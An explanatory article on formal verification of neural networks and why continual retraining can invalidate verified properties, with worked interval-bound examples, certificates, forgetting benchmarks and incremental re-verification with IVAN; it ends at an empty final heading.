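# Keeping Verified Properties of Neural Networks Through Continual Retraining

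## What does it mean to verify a neural network and to retrain it continually?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Training on examples sets the numbers inside it, called weights. Neural network verification is the field of proving statements about such functions, for example that a collision-avoidance network aboard an aircraft never outputs "clear of conflict" while another aircraft approaches head-on. Such a proof covers every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one, rather than only the inputs that someone tested.

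The proof covers one particular set of weights. People who run neural networks often retrain them as the data drift or new tasks come up. Each retraining produces a different function, and the old proof may not apply to it. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had explored how to retrain a network without losing its verified correctness.

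### Preconditions and postconditions

Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. Verification therefore has to settle for properties that capture only part of correct behaviour, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Each property requires that, for every input that satisfies a *precondition*, the network's output satisfies a *postcondition*. An input that meets the precondition but whose output fails the postcondition is a *counterexample*, and one counterexample refutes the property. A *verified property* is one that someone has proved for a particular network.

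Choosing which properties to verify is a separate problem. Albarghouthi, like others, thinks specifying properties is harder than verifying them. A network with ten verified properties can still go wrong in any situation they don't cover.

Three kinds of property recur in work on retraining. The first is *reachability*, which means that inputs from a given region can only produce outputs in a given region. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype made of 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Their property 3 is as follows.

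- Precondition: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on a nearly opposite heading. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other's at least 960.
- Postcondition: "clear of conflict" is not the winning advisory.

In these networks, the option with the lowest score is selected. Pham and Sun trained their own networks of the same design, but they rescale the inputs and select the option with the highest score. Their formula therefore looks different, although the requirement is the same.

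*Local robustness* means that small disturbances to an input don't change the label the network gives it. For an input x⁰ and a distance δ, the precondition admits every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x⁰ by at most δ, and the postcondition is that all of them get the label of x⁰. Proving this for one photograph establishes nothing about the next. The largest δ at which robustness holds also varies from point to point. At one of the five points that Katz and colleagues tried on an ACAS Xu network, they found a counterexample with δ at 0.05 and proved robustness with δ at 0.025. At another, they proved robustness with δ at 0.1, but the proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds at 0.01.

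*Individual fairness* compares two inputs. The precondition is that two people's records differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender, and the postcondition is that both people get the same label. Pham and Sun use it on a network that predicts from census data whether an adult's annual income exceeds 50,000 dollars. They certify it for ten records from the test set, which is much weaker than proving it for all pairs. Properties over pairs generally take a lot of computation to verify because the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. Katz and colleagues had the same difficulty with a global version of robustness and could prove it only on small networks.

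### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every property. Soundness is indispensable, but completeness is not, because a sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which leaves the question open without misleading the user.

Complete verification is hard because of the activation function, the non-linear step that each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is linear once we know which side of zero its input is on, and linear problems are easy to solve. But the inputs to n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample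 exists is NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

Their own verifier, Reluplex, postpones the case distinctions. It extends the simplex method, a classical procedure for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search. Reluplex repairs these violations one at a time and splits into cases only when repeated repairs of the same neuron fail. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because the tightened bounds then determined the case for all the others. Reluplex proved that property 3 holds on all 42 networks for which it was specified, taking 28,156 seconds in total, or about eleven minutes per network. Although these networks have only 300 ReLUs each, it ran out of time on four of 45 networks for property 1 and on the single network for property 7.

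The proof that Reluplex is sound covers its inference rules, but the program runs those rules in floating-point arithmetic, so the proof does not fully guarantee that the program's results are sound. The program periodically checks the accumulated rounding error, and Katz and colleagues list stronger soundness guarantees as future work.

Incomplete verifiers give up exact answers for speed. They push the whole set of inputs through the network in one pass, and at every layer they compute a simple shape that encloses all the values the neurons can take. If the final shape lies inside the postcondition, the property holds. Otherwise, there may be a real counterexample or the shape may just be too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which. The simplest shape is a box, with one lower and one upper bound per neuron. DeepPoly, the verifier that Pham and Sun use, also keeps linear relations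 between neurons, which makes its enclosures tighter. Pham and Sun estimate that, as of 2024, complete and incomplete verifiers could handle small to medium-sized networks.

### A complete proof on a small network

Computing boxes layer by layer goes by the name of *interval bound propagation*, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how it works:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − k·h2, with k = 1

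A positive y means class A, and any other value means class B. The property to prove has the precondition that x1 and x2 both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the postcondition that y is positive. At (0.5, 0.5), y = 1, so the label is A. The property is also a local robustness property, since the precondition covers all points within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) in each coordinate.

The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval, and the whole proof takes a few lines of arithmetic.

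1. x1 + x2 lies in [0.4 + 0.4, 0.6 + 0.6] = [0.8, 1.2]. ReLU changes nothing there, so h1 lies in [0.8, 1.2].
2. x1 − x2 lies in [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2]. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h2 lies in [0, 0.2].
3. y = h1 − h2 lies in [0.8 − 0.2, 1.2 − 0] = [0.6, 1.2].

The lower bound is above zero, so every point of the square belongs to class A.

The bound of 0.6 is safe but lower than necessary. For y to fall to 0.6, h1 would have to be 0.8 and h2 0.2 for the same input. The first needs x1 = x2 = 0.4 and the second needs x1 = 0.6 with x2 = 0.4, so no single input produces both. A box records the range of each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs.

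A complete verifier finds the exact minimum of y by splitting the problem into cases. Only the second ReLU needs a split, because the first ReLU's input never drops below 0.8. Where x1 is at least x2, the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.8 on the square. Where x1 is smaller than x2, h2 is zero and the output is x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.8. The true minimum is therefore 0.8, which the network reaches at x1 = x2 = 0.4, among other points. Interval bound propagation is incomplete, and its lower bound of 0.6 is too loose to prove some true properties, such as "y is at least 0.7".

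### Certificates

A counterexample is easy to check: one run of the network on that input exposes the failure. A proof that there are no counterexamples has no such obvious short record, and without a record anyone who doubts the proof must repeat the verification. Pham and Sun propose to attach a record to the network, one for each verified property. Their *certificate* is a sequence of constraints φ⁰, φ¹, …, φᵏ, one for the inputs and one for the result of each layer, that meets two conditions:

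- if the values entering a layer satisfy its constraint, then the values leaving the layer satisfy the next constraint, and this holds at every layer;
- the last constraint implies the postcondition.

The first constraint, φ⁰, encodes the precondition. Pham and Sun count the weighted sum and the activation function as separate layers, so the certificate for the small network has four entries.

| Constraint | Contents |
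|---|---|
| φ⁰ | x1 and x2 in [0.4, 0.6] |
| φ¹ | x1 + x2 in [0.8, 1.2]; x1 − x2 in [−0.2, 0.2] |
| φ² | h1 in [0.8, 1.2]; h2 in [0, 0.2] |
| φ³ | y in [0.6, 1.2], hence y > 0 |

Checking the chain takes less computation than finding it because each link involves only one layer. With intervals, the checker computes one weighted sum for each end of each neuron's range and compares the result with the stored numbers. It doesn't need to search or split cases, and when one layer's weights change, it can check that layer's link alone. The last link can be just as simple on real networks. In a certificate that Pham and Sun print for property 3, the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1.7532 and the score of the third advisory is at least 2.0411. Their networks output the advisory with the highest score, so the output cannot be "clear of conflict".

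If interval bound propagation found the bounds in the first place, storing them saves no work, because recomputing them takes about as much computation as checking them. Storing them helps when the verifier that found them needed more computation, but then the record may have to hold more than intervals. Suppose φ³ in the table were the bound "y is at least 0.8", which is true. The chain could not prove it, because h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.2 satisfy φ² but give y = 0.6. φ² would also need the relation "h1 − h2 is at least 0.8". Pham and Sun's definition allows such constraints, though their implementation stores intervals. A proof that splits into cases needs a chain for every case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

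### Continual retraining and forgetting

*Continual retraining* means updating a trained network on a sequence of new datasets, usually without all of the old data. At each step, the trainer starts from the previous network and trains it on the new dataset, aiming for good results on the new test set and all the earlier ones. The old data may be unavailable because the network came from a third party, or training on everything again may cost too much. However, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that practitioners in industry tend to retrain periodically from scratch on all data, despite the cost.

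The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of earlier learned behaviour after training on new data. Training on a new task moves the weights toward values that suit that task, and nothing keeps them near the values that suited the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed with simple networks that a little training on new data was enough to wipe out much of what had been learned before. Some researchers in the 1980s had hoped that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks when the examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

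The difficulty of the problem depends on what the network must do afterwards. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings. They illustrate these on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, which they split into five tasks of two digits each.

- In *task-incremental learning* someone names the task at test time. The network has to tell 0 from 1, say, and knows that these are the only options.
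- In *domain-incremental learning* nobody names the task, but the possible answers stay the same throughout, such as "even" or "odd". Driving in changing weather is a more natural example.
- In *class-incremental learning* new classes join one shared set of labels, and the network must in the end choose among all ten digits, including pairs that it never saw side by side in training.

The remedies in common use fall into a few families. *Weight penalties* add a charge for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation. With w for the current weights and w⁰ for their values after the previous task, it minimises

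loss on new data + ½ · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where Fᵢ, an entry of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly a small change in weight i would affect the old loss. Keeping only one number per weight treats the weights as independent, which they are not.

*Distillation* penalises changes in a network's outputs rather than its weights. The trainer keeps a copy of the old network and penalises the new one when its outputs differ from the copy's on a chosen set of inputs. A variant called learning without forgetting uses the new training data as those inputs, so the trainer stores no old examples. This works well when old and new inputs resemble each other. *Replay* mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data and adds their loss to the total.

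A trainer can also *add neurons* to the network for the new task. *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* covers designs that grow in this way, including the progressive neural network, where each task gets its own column of neurons and later columns use the features that earlier ones have learned.

Van de Ven and colleagues compared many such methods on the split digits, with similar networks and training throughout. Their figures for accuracy after all five tasks, in per cent and averaged over 20 runs, include these:

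| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with no remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that knew only the last two digits it saw would score 20 per cent in the last column. Weight penalties barely help there, though they are nearly perfect when the network is told which task it faces. The methods ranked similarly on a harder set of colour photographs in 100 classes, where replay scored 37.6 per cent in the class-incremental setting, against 49.8 for training on everything together. The task-incremental column somewhat overstates how useful the methods are, because in that setting a trainer can keep a separate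 network for every task and forget nothing. On the photographs, separate networks with the same total number of weights slightly outscored both elastic weight consolidation and replay.

All these figures are averages over a finite set of test images, whereas a verified property concerns every point of an infinite set. None of the remedies guarantees that such a property survives retraining. A weight penalty is one term in the training loss, and the optimiser will accept a larger penalty whenever the gain on the new data outweighs it. Distillation and replay act only on the inputs used in training. On the small network, replaying a thousand points from the square would leave all the other points unconstrained. Adding neurons comes closer to a guarantee if the old weights stay fixed, but where old and new classes share one set of labels, the new output neurons can outscore the old ones because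 the design does not bound their scores. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that weight penalties, replay and methods that update only some of the weights carry no formal guarantee against forgetting, so the updated network has to be validated again.

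## Why does retraining undo a proof?

Retraining the small network on a single new example is enough to break its verified property. Suppose the new example is the point (0.7, 0.4) with the label B. It lies outside the square from 0.4 to 0.6 that the property covers, so its label doesn't contradict the property. For this input, h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0.3, so the output is 1.1 − 0.3k. With k = 1 the output is 0.8, which means class A, so the network has to change to fit the new label.

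For simplicity, suppose training changes only k and minimises the usual logistic loss, which is log(1 + eʸ) for an example labelled B. This loss falls as y falls, and y falls as k grows, so every training step raises k. The network labels the new example correctly once k reaches 11/3 (about 3.67), but the loss keeps falling as k grows further, so training may well continue. At k = 6, the output at the new example is −0.7.

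The outputs inside the square have also moved. Where x1 is at least x2, the output is (x1 + x2) − k·(x1 − x2). For k above 1, this is smallest at the corner (0.6, 0.4), where it equals 1 − 0.2k. At k = 6 that is −0.2, so the network now puts this corner in class B and the property is false.

This happens because both regions share the weight k, which multiplies h2. h2 is positive at the new example and throughout the half of the square where x1 exceeds x2. The new loss has a term for (0.7, 0.4) but none for the square, so nothing in it counteracts the rise in k.

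Adding a term for the square may not be enough. Suppose the trainer replays the worst point, (0.6, 0.4) with label A, and gives it the same weight as the new example. Any k from 3.67 up to 5 would classify both points correctly, but the sum of the two losses is smallest at a k of about 5.7, which misclassifies the replayed point. The logistic loss on the new example keeps falling as its margin grows, and here that decrease outweighs the added loss on the replayed point.

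Real networks share thousands or millions of weights in this way, and retraining does more damage than random weight changes would. The loss on an old task rises steeply along only a few directions in weight space, so a random update would hardly ever point along one of them. But according to *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), training on a new task tends to push the weights in those directions, and so acts like an attack on what the network learned before.

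### True, provable and false

Changing a weight does not always make a property false. The table shows the small network as k grows. The interval minimum, 0.8 − 0.2k, is the lower bound that interval bound propagation computes for the square. The true minimum is 1 − 0.2k.

| k | Output at the new example | Interval minimum | True minimum | Status of the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | proved by the stored certificate |
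| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | true, and provable with new bounds |
| 3.8 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | true, and provable with new bounds |
| 4.5 | −0.25 | −0.1 | 0.1 | true, but intervals can't prove it |
| 6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | false |

At k = 2 the old certificate fails its check. Its last entry puts y between 0.6 and 1.2, but the stored ranges of h1 and h2 now guarantee only that y is at least 0.4. That is still above zero, so replacing the last entry completes the proof. The first two entries remain valid because the first layer didn't change.

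At k = 4.5 every point of the square still belongs to class A, but interval bound propagation returns −0.1, which does not prove this. A verifier that splits into cases would prove it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) contains a similar two-layer example with the signs reversed, where the proof needs a quantity to stay below zero. The quantity's true maximum is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6.

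At k = 6 no verifier can prove the property, because a counterexample exists. Someone has to change the weights again or give up the property.

The row for k = 3.8 matters most for the rest of the subject because it shows that this network can learn the new example and keep the proof. When k is between 3.67 and 4, the network classifies the new example correctly and interval bound propagation still proves the property. Ordinary training passes through this range without stopping because its loss doesn't distinguish these values from values above 4.

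### How far can the outputs move?

Changing a network's weights by a given amount can change its outputs by only a limited amount, whatever the network's size. Suppose a network has d layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_d, ReLU between them and no constant terms, and retraining adds a matrix Uᵢ to each Wᵢ. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let sᵢ and uᵢ be the spectral norms of Wᵢ and Uᵢ, and let B be the greatest length of any input.

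1. Let aᵢ be the vector of values leaving layer i before retraining, and aᵢ′ the same vector afterwards. Before the activation function, the two differ by (Wᵢ + Uᵢ)(aᵢ₋₁′ − aᵢ₋₁) + Uᵢaᵢ₋₁. The first part is the change that earlier layers pass on, and the second is the change that this layer adds.
2. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. So if Δᵢ is the length of aᵢ′ − aᵢ, then Δᵢ is at most (sᵢ + uᵢ)·Δᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ·(length of aᵢ₋₁).
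3. The length of aᵢ₋₁ is at most B·s₁·s₂·…·sᵢ₋₁.
4. The input doesn't change, so Δ₀ = 0. Working through the layers in order gives

change in output ≤ B · [(s₁ + u₁)·…·(s_d + u_d) − s₁·…·s_d]

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a closely related bound while studying why networks do well on new data. If no uᵢ exceeds sᵢ/d, the network's output changes by at most e·B·(s₁·…·s_d) times the sum of the ratios uᵢ/sᵢ, where e is about 2.718.

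Both bounds contain a product over layers, so depth matters. Suppose every layer has spectral norm 2 and retraining changes each layer by one per cent. With two layers the bound is 0.08·B, and with ten it is about 107·B. If every layer has norm 1 instead, the ten-layer bound is 0.105·B. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the exponential growth with depth disappears when the norms are close to one.

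The bound also shows why properties with small margins are fragile. If y is at least m on the whole input set, y stays positive after any update whose bound is below m. For small updates, the bound grows in proportion to the weight change, so reducing the margin from 1 to 0.01 makes the largest change guaranteed to preserve the property about 100 times smaller. When a property compares two scores, one may fall while the other rises, so the margin has to exceed twice the bound.

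The general bound is usually too loose to be a practical test. On the small network it limits the change in output to 1.2·(k − 1), so with a true margin of 0.8 it guarantees the property only for k below 1.67, although the property holds up to 5. The stored certificate records that h2 never exceeds 0.2 on the square. The output therefore can't fall by more than 0.2·(k − 1), which gives the exact limit of 5. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also works layer by layer, and its bound for a change in the last layer uses the values that enter that layer.

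### Every point of the region has to count

A margin argument is valid only if the limit on the change holds at every point of the input set, because the point closest to violating the property may be a different one after retraining. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) deals with this difficulty for regions of radius ε around a sample. If no point's output moves by more than some amount, the minimum over the region can't move by more than that amount either. Since samples have length at most B, points in the region have length at most B + ε, so the bound carries over with B + ε in place of B.

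Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, propose a condition that skips this step. They state as a theorem that a local robustness certificate survives retraining if no score changes by more than half the certified margin, but they measure the change only at the sample in the centre of the region. The small network is a counterexample when y is the score of class A and class B has a constant score of zero. At the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), h2 is zero, so the output is 1 for every k. Retraining to k = 6 therefore changes neither score there. The certified margin was 0.6, so the condition is met, but the property is false at k = 6.

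After Krukowski and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks in sequence, 97.7 per cent of the samples that had been certified met the condition on MNIST digits with scrambled pixels. The figures were 95.6 per cent on rotated digits and 99.0 per cent on Split CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes divided into ten tasks. These percentages show that scores at the samples themselves moved little, but they don't measure how many certificates survived. Stronger evidence comes from running interval bound propagation on the retrained networks. With the full training method, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified stayed close to ordinary accuracy.

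### Why test accuracy doesn't settle the question

Test data may include few or no points from the part of the input set where a property fails. At k = 6, the small network assigns only one seventieth of the square's area to class B, a thin triangle at the corner. Ten test points drawn evenly from the square would all miss this triangle 87 per cent of the time. At k = 5.1, the property is still false, and the triangle covers only about 1/5,000 of the square. A test set for a collision-avoidance network might also contain very few aircraft approaching head-on at the speeds that property 3 specifies.

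Accuracy can also collapse while the property still holds. With k = 0, the output is x1 + x2 wherever both inputs are positive. The property holds with a minimum of 0.8, but the network labels all those inputs A, so it cannot tell the classes apart.

An update can raise a network's average accuracy while making it misclassify some samples that it used to get right. These samples are called *negative flips*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) reports that the rate of negative flips is often about as large as the gain in accuracy from the update. Two networks trained on the same data can have similar error rates but misclassify different samples. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that an update can likewise raise average robustness while some attacks that used to fail now succeed. Pham and Sun describe their problem as a generalisation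 of this one, where the update must preserve whole properties instead of answers on single samples.

### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on robustness under retraining use attacks rather than proofs. An attack searches for a small change to a test image that makes the network answer wrongly. Any such change is a counterexample to local robustness at that image, but an attack can miss counterexamples that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of test images where the network is both correct and robust at the attack's distance.

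In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ten tasks in sequence. The networks had no access to data from earlier tasks, except where a method stores some. Ru and colleagues combined several continual learning methods with a defence that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. After each task, they attacked test images from every task so far. They conclude that new tasks easily erase the robustness the defence added. Krukowski and colleagues reprint the final results as numbers. The table gives accuracy after all ten tasks, in per cent, on the original images and under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three attacks Ru and colleagues used.

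| Method, with the defence | Rotated digits: original | Rotated digits: attacked | Split CIFAR-100: original | Split CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with no remedy | 32.3 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 10.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 80.7 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 12.6 |
| GEM (stores old examples) | 96.7 | 11.9 | 60.6 | 21.2 |
| GPM (restricts update directions) | 97.1 | 68.8 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
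| Double gradient projection | 98.1 | 81.6 | 67.2 | 36.6 |

The GEM row is the clearest case of a network that is accurate but not robust. On rotated digits, the network retains almost everything it learned, as measured by accuracy, yet AutoAttack defeats it on nearly nine images in ten. Under a weaker attack, projected gradient descent, the same network scored 76.5 per cent, so a trainer who tried only that attack would have thought it fairly robust. Ru and colleagues gave every task its own first layer, so the problem is probably worse in a fully shared network.

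Double gradient projection, their own method, allows only weight updates that approximately preserve the network's outputs at old samples and the rate at which those outputs change with the input. Preserving that rate explains much of the method's advantage over GPM, which preserves only the outputs. It still doesn't prove that a property holds throughout a region. In the small network, neither the output nor its slope at (0.45, 0.55) depends on k, so preserving them would not have prevented k from reaching 6.

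A model can also lose robustness during a single round of fine-tuning, which is retraining a large general-purpose model on one task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to produce 231 fine-tuned models from an image model trained on 14 million pictures. They attacked the models repeatedly during training, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 steps for four of the methods. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25 per cent around step 400 and then fell to about 10 per cent.

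The decline was steeper on tasks that need fine distinctions, such as telling 200 bird species apart, than on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10. Changing every weight, or only the final layer, generally gave a worse balance between accuracy and robustness than changing small parts of the inner layers. But Li and colleagues began with a model that had no defence and attacked it on the new task. Their results show that the later gains in accuracy came with a loss of robustness, but they don't measure how much earlier protection a network loses.

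*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) comes closer to that question with an experiment that removes part of a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, making it smaller, and then fine-tunes the rest. Compared with the results before fine-tuning, robustness deteriorated much faster than ordinary accuracy. The same happened even when fine-tuning repeated the original defence of training on attacked images.

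Unlike these attack experiments, Pham and Sun's experiments began with proofs about networks for collision avoidance, image recognition and income prediction. Pham and Sun report that existing continual learning methods often failed to preserve the verified properties.

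## Can the network be verified again after each update?

When retraining invalidates a proof, the simplest remedy is to verify the network again. The developer retrains the network by any method, runs the verifier on the new weights, and releases the new network only if the verifier proves every required property. Until then, the old network stays in use. If the verifier is sound, every network released this way has all the required properties, however much its weights changed.

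Verifying the network again after each update, called *re-verification*, takes verifier time at every update, and takes more if each task brings its own properties. Suppose each of ten tasks adds 100 properties, such as local robustness at 100 images. The network needs 100 checks after the first task and 1,000 after the tenth, for a total of 5,500. At one minute per check, that is almost four days of computation, and many checks take longer. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran the complete verifier Marabou on a network for handwritten digits with two layers of 256 neurons. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the largest disturbance that leaves the label unchanged, to within 0.001, which takes several checks per image. Without their improvements to the verifier, the search finished within the time limit for only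 160 images.

A check also blocks the release if it runs out of time or if an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", even though the network may satisfy the property. On the small network with k = 4.5, a trainer with only interval bound propagation would have to reject weights for which the property is true.

A failed check gives the trainer little help with the next attempt. At best the verifier returns a counterexample, which shows where the property fails but not which weights to change. At k = 6, for example, it could return the corner (0.6, 0.4), but as the last section showed, training on that point along with the new example leads to a k of about 5.7, where the property is still false. Some trainers still work in a loop, adding counterexamples to the training data, retraining and verifying again. Elsaleh and colleagues recorded a complete run of such a loop for a network that serves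 as a safety certificate for spacecraft docking. Of the 680 verification problems it produced, Marabou solved 189 without dividing up the input set, and the other 491 took 84 seconds each on average. A trainer can also repair the weights directly.

An updated network usually behaves like the old one on most inputs, so parts of the old proof may shorten the new one.

### Checking stored bounds layer by layer

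If the trainer kept a certificate, the first thing to try is checking it against the new weights, since this takes the least computation. Layers before the first changed weight need no check. At a changed layer, the checker computes new ranges from the ranges the certificate stores for the previous layer. If the new ranges lie inside the stored ones, the stored ranges are still valid at that layer and at the layers after it, up to the next changed layer, where the checker repeats the comparison. Otherwise, the checker carries the new ranges forward and compares again at the next layer. Once they fit inside the stored ranges, it can go back to using those.

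On the small network with k = 1, suppose retraining lowers the weight of x1 in the second neuron from 1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. That neuron's weighted sum is now 0.9·x1 − x2, which lies in [−0.24, 0.14] and so doesn't fit inside the stored range [−0.2, 0.2]. But ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h2 lies in [0, 0.14], which fits inside the stored range [0, 0.2]. The last link is unchanged, so the property still holds.

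Retraining usually changes every layer, though, so the checker has to go through every link, and small excesses can build up on the way.

### Reusing the case splits of an old proof

Most complete verifiers now use *branch and bound*. They first compute a lower bound on the quantity that has to stay positive. If the bound is too low to prove the property and no real counterexample turns up, they split the problem into two cases, according to whether the input to a certain ReLU is negative or at least zero. This makes the bounds tighter in both cases. They keep splitting until they have proved every case or found a counterexample.

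At k = 4.5 on the small network, the first bound is −0.1, which is too low to prove the property. The verifier then splits on the sign of x1 − x2 and computes a bound for each case, so the full proof takes three bounds. When x1 − x2 is at least zero, y equals 5.5·x2 − 3.5·x1, which is at least 0.1 on the square. When x1 − x2 is negative, y equals x1 + x2, which is at least 0.8.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) stores such a proof as a *specification tree*. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the parts the verifier proved. Every input falls into some leaf whatever the network's weights are, so proving all the leaves on the new network proves the property for that network. The paper's tool, IVAN, uses the old tree to verify the new network.

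1. *Reuse.* IVAN starts from the leaves instead of the root. If retraining moved k from 4.5 to 4.8, it would compute only the two leaf bounds, which are 0.04 and 0.8. A tree with n splits has n + 1 leaves, so this saves n of the 2n + 1 bounds, along with the time spent on choosing splits. If a leaf's bound is now too low, IVAN splits that leaf further.
2. *Pruning.* Some of the old splits did little good. IVAN scores each split by how much it raised the lower bound, using the half that gained less. If the score is no higher than a threshold θ, IVAN removes the split, attaches the subtree of the half that gained less in its place, and discards the other subtree. The pruned tree has fewer leaves and still covers every input.
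3. *Reordering.* When a leaf needs another split, a verifier normally gives each remaining ReLU a score H and splits on the highest. IVAN uses α·H + (1 − α)·(G − θ) instead, where G is the average gain from splitting on that ReLU in the old proof. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the usual score counts.

In a four-ReLU example from Ugare and colleagues, verifying the changed network from scratch requires computing nine bounds, compared with five when starting from the leaves of the old tree and three when starting from the leaves of the pruned tree.

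IVAN recomputes every leaf's bound on the new weights, so an outdated tree can waste time but can't lead to a false proof. Ugare and colleagues prove that the method stays sound and complete. Both networks must have the same architecture, so IVAN can't be used on a network that has gained neurons.

They also derive a limit on weight changes for the case where only the last layer changes. Within that limit, the old tree is certain to work. On the small network, the weakest leaf at k = 4.5 has a bound of 0.1, and the pair (h1, h2) entering the last layer has a length of at most 1.2. Raising k by d lowers y by at most 1.2·d, so the tree is certain to work for d up to 0.083, or k up to about 4.58. In fact, it works for every k below 5. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which changed weights throughout the network.

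### How much time IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on *quantisation*, which rounds the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers so that the network runs faster. As a stress test, they also changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The table gives the time to verify from scratch divided by the time with IVAN, so a number below 1 means IVAN was slower. The properties are local robustness for all networks except ACAS Xu, which has reachability properties like property 3. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

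| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
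| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Most of the savings come from hard problems. On one problem for the fully connected digit network, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because pruning had cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. On the same network, 83 easier problems gained little or nothing, but they took only 16 seconds in total. Pruning and reordering matter too, because reuse alone was slower than starting from scratch on the wide network with 8-bit weights.

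IVAN saves less time as the weights change more, and with changes of 10 per cent it was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues explain that the new network then needs a different tree, so IVAN starts from poor splits. They add that even a random change of 2 per cent alters a network more than quantisation or fine-tuning does in practice, but they timed IVAN only on quantisation and random changes.

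The reuse features already in general-purpose solvers don't seem to help as much. Ugare and colleagues tried the warm start feature of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which begins the search from an earlier solution, but the speed-up was insignificant.

### Finding counterexamples sooner

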